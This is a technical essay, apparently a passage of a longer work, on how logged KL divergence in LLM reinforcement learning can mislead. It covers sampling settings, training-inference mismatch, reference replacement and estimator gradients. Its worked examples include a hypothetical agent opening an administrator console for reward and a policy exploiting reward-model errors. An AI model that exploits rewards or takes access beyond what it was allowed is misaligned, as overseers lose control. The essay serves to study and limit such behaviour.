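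Noise therefore can't explain the KL of −5,529.82 that a user logged in *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. TRL printed a warning that the generation settings might be responsible, and the user had tried several remedies, including a minimum length, which the FAQ warns about. But the same run also produced infinite or undefined probabilities, so a numerical failure is at least as plausible a cause as the generation settings.

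### Temperature, forced stops and length limits

A sampling temperature T divides the logits by T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Suppose the code samples at a temperature of 0.6 but scores at 1. Before fine-tuning, a model with next-token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 samples with probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. The sampling distribution then diverges from the reference by 0.028 nats per token, or 28 nats over 1,000 such tokens, but the logged KL is again zero.

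Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's 2019 training code, which avoids this error by dividing the logits by the sampling temperature T before scoring. In an informal test without that step, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. As with truncation, the developer must decide whether to apply the same step to the reference. Dividing both models' logits by T gives the KL between two sharpened models.

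If a length limit only cuts the text off, the KL is still correct for the shortened text. It is wrong if the code also appends an end symbol at the cut and scores it as if the policy had sampled it. If the policy would have ended there with probability 0.0001 and the reference with probability 0.01, the appended symbol lowers the response's KL estimate by 4.6 nats. Policies that have learned to write long responses will often be less likely than the reference to end at the cut, so the error hides part of their divergence. Leaving the appended symbol out of the sum corrects the error.

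OpenAI's 2019 code could instead make the KL too high. It sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the style tasks), even past an end-of-text symbol, then cut each response at a period before the reward model scored it. A KL summed over all 24 tokens includes text that did not affect the reward, so it overstates the divergence of the scored text. OpenAI's later summarization code stops at the end-of-text symbol.

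Some training systems also drop whole responses. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that filtering responses by reward, or deferring long ones to a later batch, makes a response's inclusion in the batch depend on its outcome. Suppose the KL estimate averages 10 nats over 90% of responses and 80 nats over the longest 10%. The KL is 17 nats, but the logged value is 10 if the long responses are left out. Computing KL before any filtering avoids this error.

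### The deployed model has its own KL

Even a correct KL from training describes only the sampling settings used in training. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the generator's probabilities with the trainer's by sampling from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at a temperature of 1.0 without top-p. The recommended settings for using the model are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

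Such a change of settings can drastically alter the KL when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and training reverses them. When both models are sampled ordinarily, the KL is 0.0008 nats. If the developer deploys the policy with greedy decoding, it always outputs B, and its KL from the ordinarily sampled reference is 0.71 nats, almost 900 times as large. If the reference is also decoded greedily, it always outputs A, so the KL between the two is infinite.

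A system prompt can change a model's output distribution without any training. If an instruction makes the model always do something it would otherwise do in one response out of 1,000, the instructed model is at least 6.9 nats from the uninstructed one. Giving the reference the same instruction removes those nats from the comparison, but the KL that training added may still change, as it may with any change of prompt. To find K for a deployed model, a developer has to sample with the deployed prompt and settings, record the probabilities the sampler used, and compare them with the reference's.

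### Samples from an older policy

Generating text takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers often reuse a batch for several updates or let the generator keep using old weights while training continues. The text then comes from an older policy, π_old, but the log-ratios are computed with the current one. As a result, the KL estimate can be too high or too low for the current policy, which is the one of interest here.

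Suppose the reference gives two outcomes 0.5 each, the old policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the current policy 0.9 and 0.1. The current policy's KL is 0.368 nats. Averaged over samples from the old policy, k1 gives −0.291 and k3 gives 1.042. Importance weights fix this by multiplying each sample's value by π(y)/π_old(y), which is 1.5 for the first outcome and 0.25 for the second. The weighted average of k1 is then exactly 0.368. (DeepSeek's V3.2 model applies the same kind of weight, token by token, to the k3 penalty in its training objective.)

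For whole responses, these weights are very noisy, for the same reason as k3 on whole responses. Weighting each token separately is less noisy but only a partial correction. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the distribution of the prefixes before it. The prefix distribution matters in practice, since Li and colleagues saw training runs collapse without any sign of it in a KL measured on the old policy's prefixes.

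They also measured how fast samples go stale by training two small Qwen3 models on the Countdown puzzle for 40 updates while the generator kept its initial weights. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gap between a response's log-probabilities under the trained model and the generator grew by about 0.7 nats per update. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting had become unreliable by update 11, when the gap was only 0.15 nats per token. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, had by then fallen below half of the batch. Systems that refresh the generator every few updates will have smaller gaps. A developer who wants the KL of a finished model can avoid staleness by drawing new samples from the final weights.

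However, copying the weights to the generator doesn't always bring it up to date. Trainers usually keep weights as 32-bit numbers and send the generator a copy in BF16, a 16-bit format. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that all six open-source training frameworks examined round each weight to the nearest BF16 value. Neighboring values differ by roughly 1/128 of the weight, so the copy stays the same until the accumulated change exceeds about half that gap. On Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the generator's weights changed per update, and the generator was 50 to 150 updates behind.

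The usual check missed this lag because the trainer also computed its probabilities from rounded weights. The check showed an average absolute log-ratio of about 0.01 per token, but the average between the 32-bit weights and the generator's copy was 0.10 to 0.16 on mathematics problems and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, an average of 0.10 would correspond to a KL of about 0.008 nats per token, or 8 nats over 1,000 tokens, and an average of 0.45 to about 0.16 nats per token, or 160 nats over 1,000 tokens.

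A KL measured on the generator's text can therefore describe a different model from the saved 32-bit checkpoint. In these experiments, the checkpoint sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below its rounded copy. Gao and Gao propose rounding weights up or down at random, so that each rounded weight equals the original on average, and training on the copy that the generator uses. This kept the hidden gap at about 0.01. For reporting, it is enough to measure KL on the exact weights that people will run.

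### Same weights, different probabilities

The generator and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token even when their weights are identical. Generation programs such as vLLM and SGLang use fast routines that add numbers in a different order from training programs such as FSDP and Megatron, and because each addition is rounded, the order can change the result. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that for some tokens from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. They also found that vLLM didn't directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they modified it to do so.

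Extreme differences between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities are rare, but small ones matter too. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. When vLLM generated the samples instead, the average log-probability gap per token on Qwen3-1.7B was small, though a few tokens were off by about 1 nat. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run with the matching generator reached a validation reward of 0.534, while the vLLM run's reward rose at first and then fell to 0.067.

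The same work shows how a KL log can miss the problem. In one setup on the smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 updates, while the k1 and k3 estimates stayed nearly flat. These estimates measured divergence from the preceding policy, not from the reference. A KL from the reference has the same weakness if the trainer supplies both probabilities, because the calculation then doesn't use the generator's probabilities.

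Much of the gap depends on numerical precision. BF16 has 7 bits for the fractional part of a number and FP16 has 10, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. *Relax* (2026), a training-system paper, reports a smaller but still large improvement on Qwen3-4B, with the average absolute log-probability difference falling from 0.0122 to 0.0016. When Li and colleagues ran the generator in the 8-bit format FP8, the discrepancy was about 0.02 nats per token, compared with less than 0.001 in BF16, and about 8.9 nats on long responses.

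Mixture-of-experts models have another source of error, the router in each layer that sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the token goes to, and the output can change substantially. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and rescored them in Megatron. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

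Yu and colleagues found that errors in a dense model, which has no router, look like ordinary rounding, while errors in mixture-of-experts models include rare, very large ones. These large errors make exact importance weights so variable that the team caps them, which slightly biases the result. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that outdated model weights can also change the routing, which adds to the problem.

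Ma and colleagues used k3 to estimate KL(s‖π), the KL of the generator from the trainer, which is exactly the amount by which a logged k1 falls short. The table extends their estimates to longer responses, assuming a constant KL per token, and adds the FP8 and truncation values from above.

| Source of the gap | Per token (nats) | Over 1,000 tokens | Over 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, Qwen3-8B | 0.00064 | 0.64 | 5.1 |
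| Mixture of experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0015 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Same model, with routing replay | 0.00075 | 0.75 | 6 |
| FP8 generator | 0.02 | 20 | 160 |
| Truncation that keeps 0.9 of the probability | 0.105 | 105 | 843 |

Careless sampling settings can thus cause far more error than rounding does. The value in the FP8 row may be too high for long responses, since Li and colleagues measured it on a short puzzle task.

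### Saving the routing and the sampling mask

Ma and colleagues introduced the routing replay in the table. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones when it scores the text. This halved the estimated KL between the two programs and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system with this feature, notes that replay does nothing for dense models and may help only a little when the generator also runs on old weights.

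*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the same fix, called Keep Routing, which the company has used since its V3-0324 model and found crucial for stable training. It also describes a fix for truncated sampling, called Keep Sampling Mask, in which the generator saves which tokens top-k or top-p kept at each position and the trainer restricts the current policy to those tokens. Developers can then use truncation in training without causing a mismatch between the sampled and scored distributions.

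The saved mask's effect on the KL depends on whether the code also applies it to the reference, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't specify. If only the policy is restricted, the log-ratio correctly compares the truncated policy with the full reference. Before training, when the two models are identical, a mask that keeps 0.9 of the probability then gives a KL of 0.105 nats per token. If the reference is restricted too, the KL starts at zero, but the log-ratio can miss almost any change. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, and the reference gives it a probability of one in a million. After the mask, both models give the token a probability of 1, so the log-ratio is zero, even though the truncated policy is 13.8 nats from the full reference.

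Developers can also correct the logged figure without changing training. The verl library has an optional metric that averages the generator's log-probability minus the trainer's over all tokens. In *Rollout Correction*, Li labels it a KL and notes that it can be negative. It estimates KL(s‖π) per token, so adding it to the logged k1 cancels the trainer's probabilities and leaves the log-ratio between the generator and the reference. This works if both averages cover the same tokens with the same weights, and if the generator returns the probabilities it sampled from, after temperature and truncation. The documentation's sample code gives a warning when the metric's absolute value exceeds 0.1. A mismatch of 0.1 per token adds up to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a run can pass this check with a mismatch much larger than its reported KL.

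### When the mismatch is as large as the reported KL

If the logged k1 equals the mismatch, the generator's true KL is twice the logged value. In the measurements above, the mismatch is about 0.0006 nats per token for the dense model, 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.02 for the FP8 generator. At a logged k1 of 0.01 nats per token, the mismatch would add 6% to the logged value for the dense model, 15% for the mixture-of-experts model and 200% for the FP8 generator.

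The mismatch matters most when the KL budget is small. For a 1,000-token response from the dense model, the mismatch of 0.64 nats raises the σ√(2K) bound by only 3% if the logged KL is 10 nats, but raises it from 0.45σ to 1.2σ if the logged KL is 0.1 nats.

A developer can measure this floor before training, when the policy and the reference are the same model. They generate text with the intended software and settings, then average the generator's log-probability minus the one the trainer computes for the reference. Any value clearly above zero comes from the sampling settings or the software. If people would run the reference in the same generation software, scoring both models there with the same settings removes the floor, because identical models then get the same probabilities, apart from variation between runs.

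## Which reference is the divergence measured from?

A KL value measures the divergence between two particular models. Training code can compare the policy with a recent version of itself, a reference that changes during training, or the model that training started from. The label "KL" is used for all of these comparisons in logs and papers.

| Policy compared with | Metrics that record it | What it shows |
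|---|---|---|
| A recent version of itself | `policy/approxkl_avg` in TRL's PPO trainer, `actor/ppo_kl` in verl | Whether updates are too large |
| The current reference | `objective/kl` in TRL's PPO trainer, `kl` in its GRPO trainer | The divergence that the penalty charges for |
| The starting model | The same metrics as for the current reference, but only if that reference never changes | How far training has moved the model in total |

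A budget argument usually needs the KL from the starting model, because the KL between successive policies can stay tiny throughout a run that changes the model completely. Hugging Face warns in its PPO documentation that `policy/approxkl_avg` and `objective/kl` are different quantities. Measuring KL from a recent version of the model comes from trust-region methods, which keep each update small. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO among the methods that constrain the divergence between successive policies to keep improvement stable.

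The word "reference" alone doesn't identify the model a paper measured divergence from. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a frozen snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. But some experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train models from scratch, so they have no earlier model to use as a reference. In those experiments, the GRPO baseline penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the batch. Its KL coefficient is 0.04, the same as in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, so the two setups look alike unless the reader checks the reference.

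### Replacing the reference during training

*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each round, which resets the KL to zero. The policy then trains for a fixed number of steps, with the KL measured from that copy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applies the same idea on a fixed schedule, replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, ran for 10,400 steps. Just before the end, the KL in its training objective measured divergence from the policy at step 10,000, so it reflected changes made in less than 4% of the run. DeepSeek-AI explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration and stability.

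Long runs may also replace the reference when progress stalls. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes this method as prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). According to the survey, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reset the reference this way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's internal state. KL jumped suddenly around some of these plateaus. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. Each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so the experiment can't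 show which change helped.

Replacing the reference gives the logged KL a sawtooth shape, since it climbs between replacements and drops to zero at each one. The model's weights don't change at a replacement, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has returned to its earlier behavior. Readers can't infer the replacement schedule from the name of the method or the KL coefficient. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a TRL configuration for DeepSeek-R1 with the paper's coefficient of 0.001 but without reference updates, so a run with that configuration would log KL from a fixed reference.

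Replacement also weakens the penalty. As the first section explained, the best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales them. If training reaches this optimum and the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds with the same reward, the policy is proportional to

ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

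where ref is the original reference. A single round with a coefficient of β/k has the same optimum. Ten complete rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much divergence as one round at β = 0.01.

### References that follow the policy

Instead of replacing the reference all at once, a trainer can move it gradually. Zhang and Ba, whose top-k estimator appeared earlier, use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights, which they call an EMA anchor:

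new anchor weights = η · old anchor weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

The recommended settings for the EMA anchor are η = 0.99 and an update every 10 training steps. The anchor needs no extra memory for weights, since a trainer with a KL penalty already stores a reference. On question answering with a search engine, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with an EMA anchor raised average accuracy across seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%.

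The KL from an EMA anchor can level off while the policy keeps moving. Zhang and Ba analyze the lag, which is the difference between the policy's weights and the anchor's. If the reward gradient g stays roughly constant, the lag in a given direction settles at

αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

where α is the learning rate and λ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in that direction. (The formula assumes an anchor update at every step.) Once the lag has settled, the policy and the anchor move at the same speed. For a fixed reference, η is 1 and the lag settles at g/(βλ), where the penalty cancels the reward gradient and the policy stops. A flat KL curve can therefore mean that the policy has stopped or that the reference is keeping up with it.

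The difference is easy to calculate for normal distributions. The KL between two normal distributions with a variance of 1 is half the squared difference between their means. Suppose training moves the policy's mean by 1 every 1,000 steps, always in the same direction. The table gives the KL in nats just before any replacement.

| Training steps | From the starting model | From a reference replaced every 1,000 steps | From an EMA anchor |
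|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

With the recommended settings, the EMA anchor ends up about 1,000 steps behind the policy. The KL between successive policies stays at only 0.0000005 nats.

TRL offers a mixture of the two methods, which Hugging Face traces to an earlier method called TR-DPO. The option is off by default. If a developer turns it on, the default settings replace the reference every 512 steps with a mix of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. If the policy moved at a constant speed, the reference would eventually lag it by about 341 steps just after each update and 853 steps just before the next. The logged KL would keep rising and falling by a factor of about six without returning to zero.

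### Why the KLs of separate stages do not add up

In the last row of the table, a developer who replaced the reference every 1,000 steps would have logged 0.5 nats for each of ten stages. These sum to 5 nats, but the policy is 50 nats from the starting model. The σ√(2K) bound on the gain in reward is 1σ for one stage's KL, 3.2σ for the sum and 10σ for the 50 nats. If the reward is the sampled number itself, the policy's gain is exactly 10σ.

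The reason is visible with two stages. Call the starting model π₀, the policy after the first stage π₁ and the final policy π₂. For any single response, the log-ratios of the two stages do add up. Averaging them over the final policy's responses gives

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + average under π₂ of log(π₁/π₀)

If the second stage of fine-tuning measures KL from the first stage's policy π₁, the final policy π₂'s divergence from the starting model π₀ is the second stage's KL plus the average of log(π₁/π₀) over responses from π₂. The first stage's logged KL averages log(π₁/π₀) over responses from π₁ instead, so adding the two logged KLs can give the wrong total. If the second stage further raises the probability of responses that the first stage made more likely, the average under π₂ is higher and the sum is too low. If the second stage reverses the first, the sum is too high. For example, if the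 policy is a Gaussian with unit variance and its mean shifts by 1 and then by −1, each stage logs a KL of 0.5 nats, although the final policy is identical to the starting model.

For normal distributions, the sum of the stages' KL values equals the divergence from the starting policy when the stages move the mean in perpendicular directions. Ten stages of 0.5 nats each can leave the policy anywhere from 0 to 50 nats from its start, depending on their directions.

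Hoy and colleagues measured KL from both the preceding checkpoint and the base model. As described in the section on prompts, their last training stage undid most of the earlier drift on yes-or-no questions. That stage necessarily had a positive KL from the preceding checkpoint, so adding it to a running total would have raised the total even as the model moved back toward the base model on those questions. Liu and colleagues plot KL for their successive runs but do not report the final model's KL from the model they started with.

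The sum can also be far too low when training gradually makes a rare behavior common. In the next example, training changes how often one behavior occurs but keeps everything else in the same relative proportions, and the developer replaces the reference after each stage.

| Frequency before | Frequency after | KL for the stage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
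| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.64 |

The logged KL is at most 0.64 nats in any stage and totals 1.3 nats across stages, but the final policy is 13.6 nats from the starting model. The early stages matter most for safety because they turn an almost nonexistent behavior into one that training can easily reinforce, yet their logged KL values are very small.

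*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) assumes, based on how KL grew in its experiments, that the square root of KL adds up over repeated rounds of training, rather than KL itself. This assumption is exact for normal distributions that move in one direction. But in the rare-behavior example it gives 4.3 nats instead of 13.6, so it is not a safe general correction.

A developer can still get a valid bound on the total gain in average reward by adding up the limits for each stage. Stage i can raise the average reward by at most σᵢ√(2Kᵢ), where Kᵢ is the stage's KL and σᵢ is the scale of the reward under the stage's reference. The developer needs a σ for every intermediate policy, unless the reward lies between 0 and 1, in which case 1/2 always works.

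Even this bound soon becomes useless when training has many stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 26 intervals of 400 steps. If the policy ended each interval just 0.003 nats per response from that interval's reference, the limits on the gain in a pass-or-fail reward would add up to 1, the largest gain possible.

### When the starting model is already fine-tuned

Even a fixed reference may result from several earlier stages of training. Liu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A KL measured from that model would reflect changes made during all eight of their runs, but not those made during this earlier training.

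DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI built the first fine-tuning set by filtering and rewriting responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Behavior can therefore pass from one model to another through training data, without any logged KL value that measures the divergence between them.

In a budget argument, KL should be measured from the model whose behavior is assumed to be known. If the argument relies on a pretrained model's resemblance to human writing, that model is the reference, and the KL must include the change from supervised fine-tuning. If it relies on extensive tests of the supervised model, KL from the supervised model is enough. In both cases, μ and σ must come from the model that KL is measured from.

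A recently replaced reference can also be the right one if developers measure the reward model's errors again on responses from the new reference, for example after retraining the reward model. The KL from the new reference, combined with the scale of those errors, limits how much the average overestimate can grow. The earlier stages don't enter this calculation because the new measurements already include their effects. This reasoning fails if developers copy the policy into the reference and assume the old test results still hold.

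Another option is to restart every round from the same base policy, so KL from that policy doesn't build up across rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found this the most robust way to start each round, although it left less room for optimization.

### Measuring the total at the end

A developer can measure the total divergence with only the final model and a saved copy of the chosen starting model. The developer samples responses from the final model under deployment conditions and averages their total log-ratios. If the true KL is 50 nats and the log-ratios are roughly normal, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.3 nats. Scoring the same responses with saved intermediate checkpoints would also show how much each stage contributed.

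The two models must score the same tokens after the same prompts. If fine-tuning introduced special chat or reasoning markers, the starting model may give them almost no probability, so a few markers can add many nats. Those nats belong in the KL over token sequences, but the KL over answers, described in the section on length, can leave them out if the markers don't affect the outcomes that matter.

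The method in the section on length, which uses success rates to compute a lower limit on KL, works even when a report doesn't give the KL from the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so its KL from the starting model on those problems was at least 0.96 nats per response, however often DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference.

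## Does a KL penalty control the divergence?

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model during training, and The RLHF Book calls it the most popular form of regularization in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. But a stated KL coefficient β does not guarantee that the policy stayed close. Training follows the penalty's gradient, which is how the penalty changes with each of the model's weights, and code that estimates the value of KL correctly on average can still get the gradient wrong.

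### Why the samples matter

In the definition of KL, the sum of π(y) · log(π(y)/ref(y)), the policy appears twice. Changing the weights changes the log-ratio of each response, and it also changes how often the policy writes that response. If k(y) is any unbiased estimator of KL, the gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E_π[ ∇k(y) ] + E_π[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which traces the arithmetic from the weights to a final number but can't trace the random draw of a response. Differentiating the average of k over a batch of samples therefore gives only the first part of the gradient.

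Developers can put a KL estimator in the loss or in the reward. If it is in the loss, the software differentiates it, which gives the first part of the gradient. If it is in the reward, the code treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the response's reward. The reinforcement learning method then multiplies it by ∇log π(y), which gives the second part. PPO typically has k1 in the reward, and GRPO has k3 in the loss.

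Tang and Munos derived the gradient of each estimator when it is used in the loss and the response is a single choice. The reference doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π(y). Its average is the sum of π · ∇π/π, which is the gradient of the total probability, and this is zero because the total is always 1. Using k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training but no pull toward the reference, however large β is.

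k2 is half the squared log-ratio, so its derivative is the log-ratio times ∇log π(y). This is the correct gradient, and putting k1 in the reward produces the same expression. k2 therefore has an unbiased gradient even though it is a biased estimator of KL.

The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) · ∇log π(y), with r = ref(y)/π(y) as before. The first term, ∇log π(y), averages to zero over the policy's responses. In the second, weighting by r turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference's, so the expected derivative is −E_ref[∇log π(y)]. This is the gradient of KL(ref‖π), whereas k3 itself estimates KL(π‖ref).

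The table shows the average slope of the penalty with respect to π(A) for the three two-outcome policies from the section on estimators. The reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A positive slope pushes π(A) back down toward 0.5.

| π(A) | Correct slope (k2 in loss, k1 in reward) | k1 in loss | k3 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.202 | −0.001 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | 4.44 | −2.25 |
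| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 49.5 | −44.9 |

When the policy is close to the reference, k3 in the loss gives almost exactly the correct slope. Farther away, it pulls the policy back much too strongly in this example. k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. At π(A) = 0.9, a sample of B has a k3 of 2.39 and a sample of A only 0.14, so the penalty falls mainly on B, which the policy already produces less often than the reference does. The last two columns are the two parts of the gradient, so they add up to the correct slope.

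When k3 is used in the loss, its pull toward the reference model comes entirely from the term r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that weighting this term by λ multiplies the pull by λ. A developer who fitted λ to make the KL estimate more accurate and then differentiated that estimate would unintentionally change the strength of the penalty.

### The same β, a different policy

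Without a reward, both orders of KL lead training to the same place, because each is zero only when the policy equals the reference. With a reward, they have different optima. The first section gave the best policy under the intended objective, which multiplies ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. Under a penalty on KL(ref‖π), the best policy is instead

π(y) = β · ref(y) / (c − r(y))

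where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In tests with 100 outcomes and random rewards, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 in the loss converged to this second policy.

The difference is large for rare behavior. Suppose one behavior earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1.

| Frequency under the reference | Best policy, intended penalty | KL(π‖ref), nats | Best policy, k3 in loss | KL(π‖ref), nats |
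|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.995% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.19 | 90% | 12.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 45 million | 0.0000002 | 90% | 24.5 |

k3 in the loss is slightly stricter than intended for common behavior but hardly restrains the policy for rare behavior. KL(ref‖π) is about 2.3 nats in both of the last two rows because it mostly measures how much of the reference's usual behavior the policy has given up. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the σ√(2K) bound on the gain is 0.62σ at the intended optimum and 4.9σ at the one that k3 leads to. A run may never sample such a rare behavior, and then neither penalty makes a difference. If it does, k3 in the loss provides little protection against the kind of exploit that a KL budget is meant to limit.

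*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the weakness by comparing the coefficients that multiply ∇log π(y). The correct coefficient is the log-ratio, which keeps growing as the policy raises a response's probability. The coefficient for k3 in the loss is 1 − r, which never exceeds 1, even at a log-ratio of 13.7. When the log-ratio is negative, k3's coefficient is too large in magnitude. At a log-ratio of −5, it is −147. The paper recommends k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and notes that ProRL, the long-training method from the previous section, uses k2.

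### What token-by-token penalties leave out

For a response of many tokens, the correct gradient also has to account for where each token leads. Write L_s for the log-ratio of token s. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* gives the full gradient of the sequence-level KL as

∇KL = E_π[ Σ over t of ( L_t + L_{t+1} + … + L_T ) · ∇log π(y_t | prefix) ]

The coefficient on each token's gradient, ∇log π(y_t | prefix), is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the prefix fixes them, and the gradient times any fixed number averages to zero.

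A loss that applies k2 to each token separately keeps only L_t. It correctly penalizes the divergence at position t but ignores how the choice of token affects later divergence. Applying k2 to the whole response's log-ratio restores the missing terms but adds noise. Applying k3 to each token also ignores the effect on later divergence, and it uses KL(ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖ref) for each next token. Because the prefixes still come from the policy, its average gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

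The full and token-level gradients can push a policy in opposite directions, as they do for the agent with the administrator console from the section on prompts. The reference opens the console in 1% of episodes and the policy in 90%, and opening it leads to another 20 nats of divergence. The slope of the total KL with respect to the probability of opening the console is therefore 26.8, of which 6.8 comes from the decision itself and 20 from the later divergence. With β = 0.05, the slope of the full penalty is 1.34, while the token-level gradient counts only the decision and uses a slope of 0.34. If opening the console raises the expected reward by 1, the full gradient makes the agent open it less often, and the token-level gradient makes the agent open it more often.

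Tang and Munos tested these differences on Llama 3 models. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and plotted reward against sequence-level KL. Using k3 in the loss gave a curve similar to that of the correct token-level gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that KL was nearly the same in both directions. Using k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL, as expected, because on average it does not push the policy toward the reference.

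They then created a large divergence by using a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to reduce its KL from that reference. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the KL, but using k3 in the loss lowered it only a little. The full-sequence gradient lowered it faster than any token-level version, especially with methods that reduce the gradient's noise. The choice of gradient thus made a large difference when the policy was far from the reference, though it had made little difference when there was little divergence to reduce.

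### Four placements compared

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, using fresh samples from the current policy for every update. The reward was whether the final answer was correct. They tested the models on two other sets of mathematics problems, and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions to see how well the training carried over.

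| Placement | Gradient of sequence-level KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Biased | Stable |

In theory, k1 in the loss should behave like no penalty, and some of the Qwen runs did behave that way. The team suggests that its noise destabilized the others. They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to that placement's high bias and variance. The negative slopes in the two-outcome table suggest, more specifically, that the collapse happens because the penalty makes a token even rarer once the policy underuses it.

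k1 in the reward gave more accurate models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on the science questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 6.21% on an accuracy of 50% would bring it to 53.1%.

Another experiment supports the gradient explanation. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even k3 gives an unbiased gradient. The team trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1, and all three unbiased setups (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both) outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

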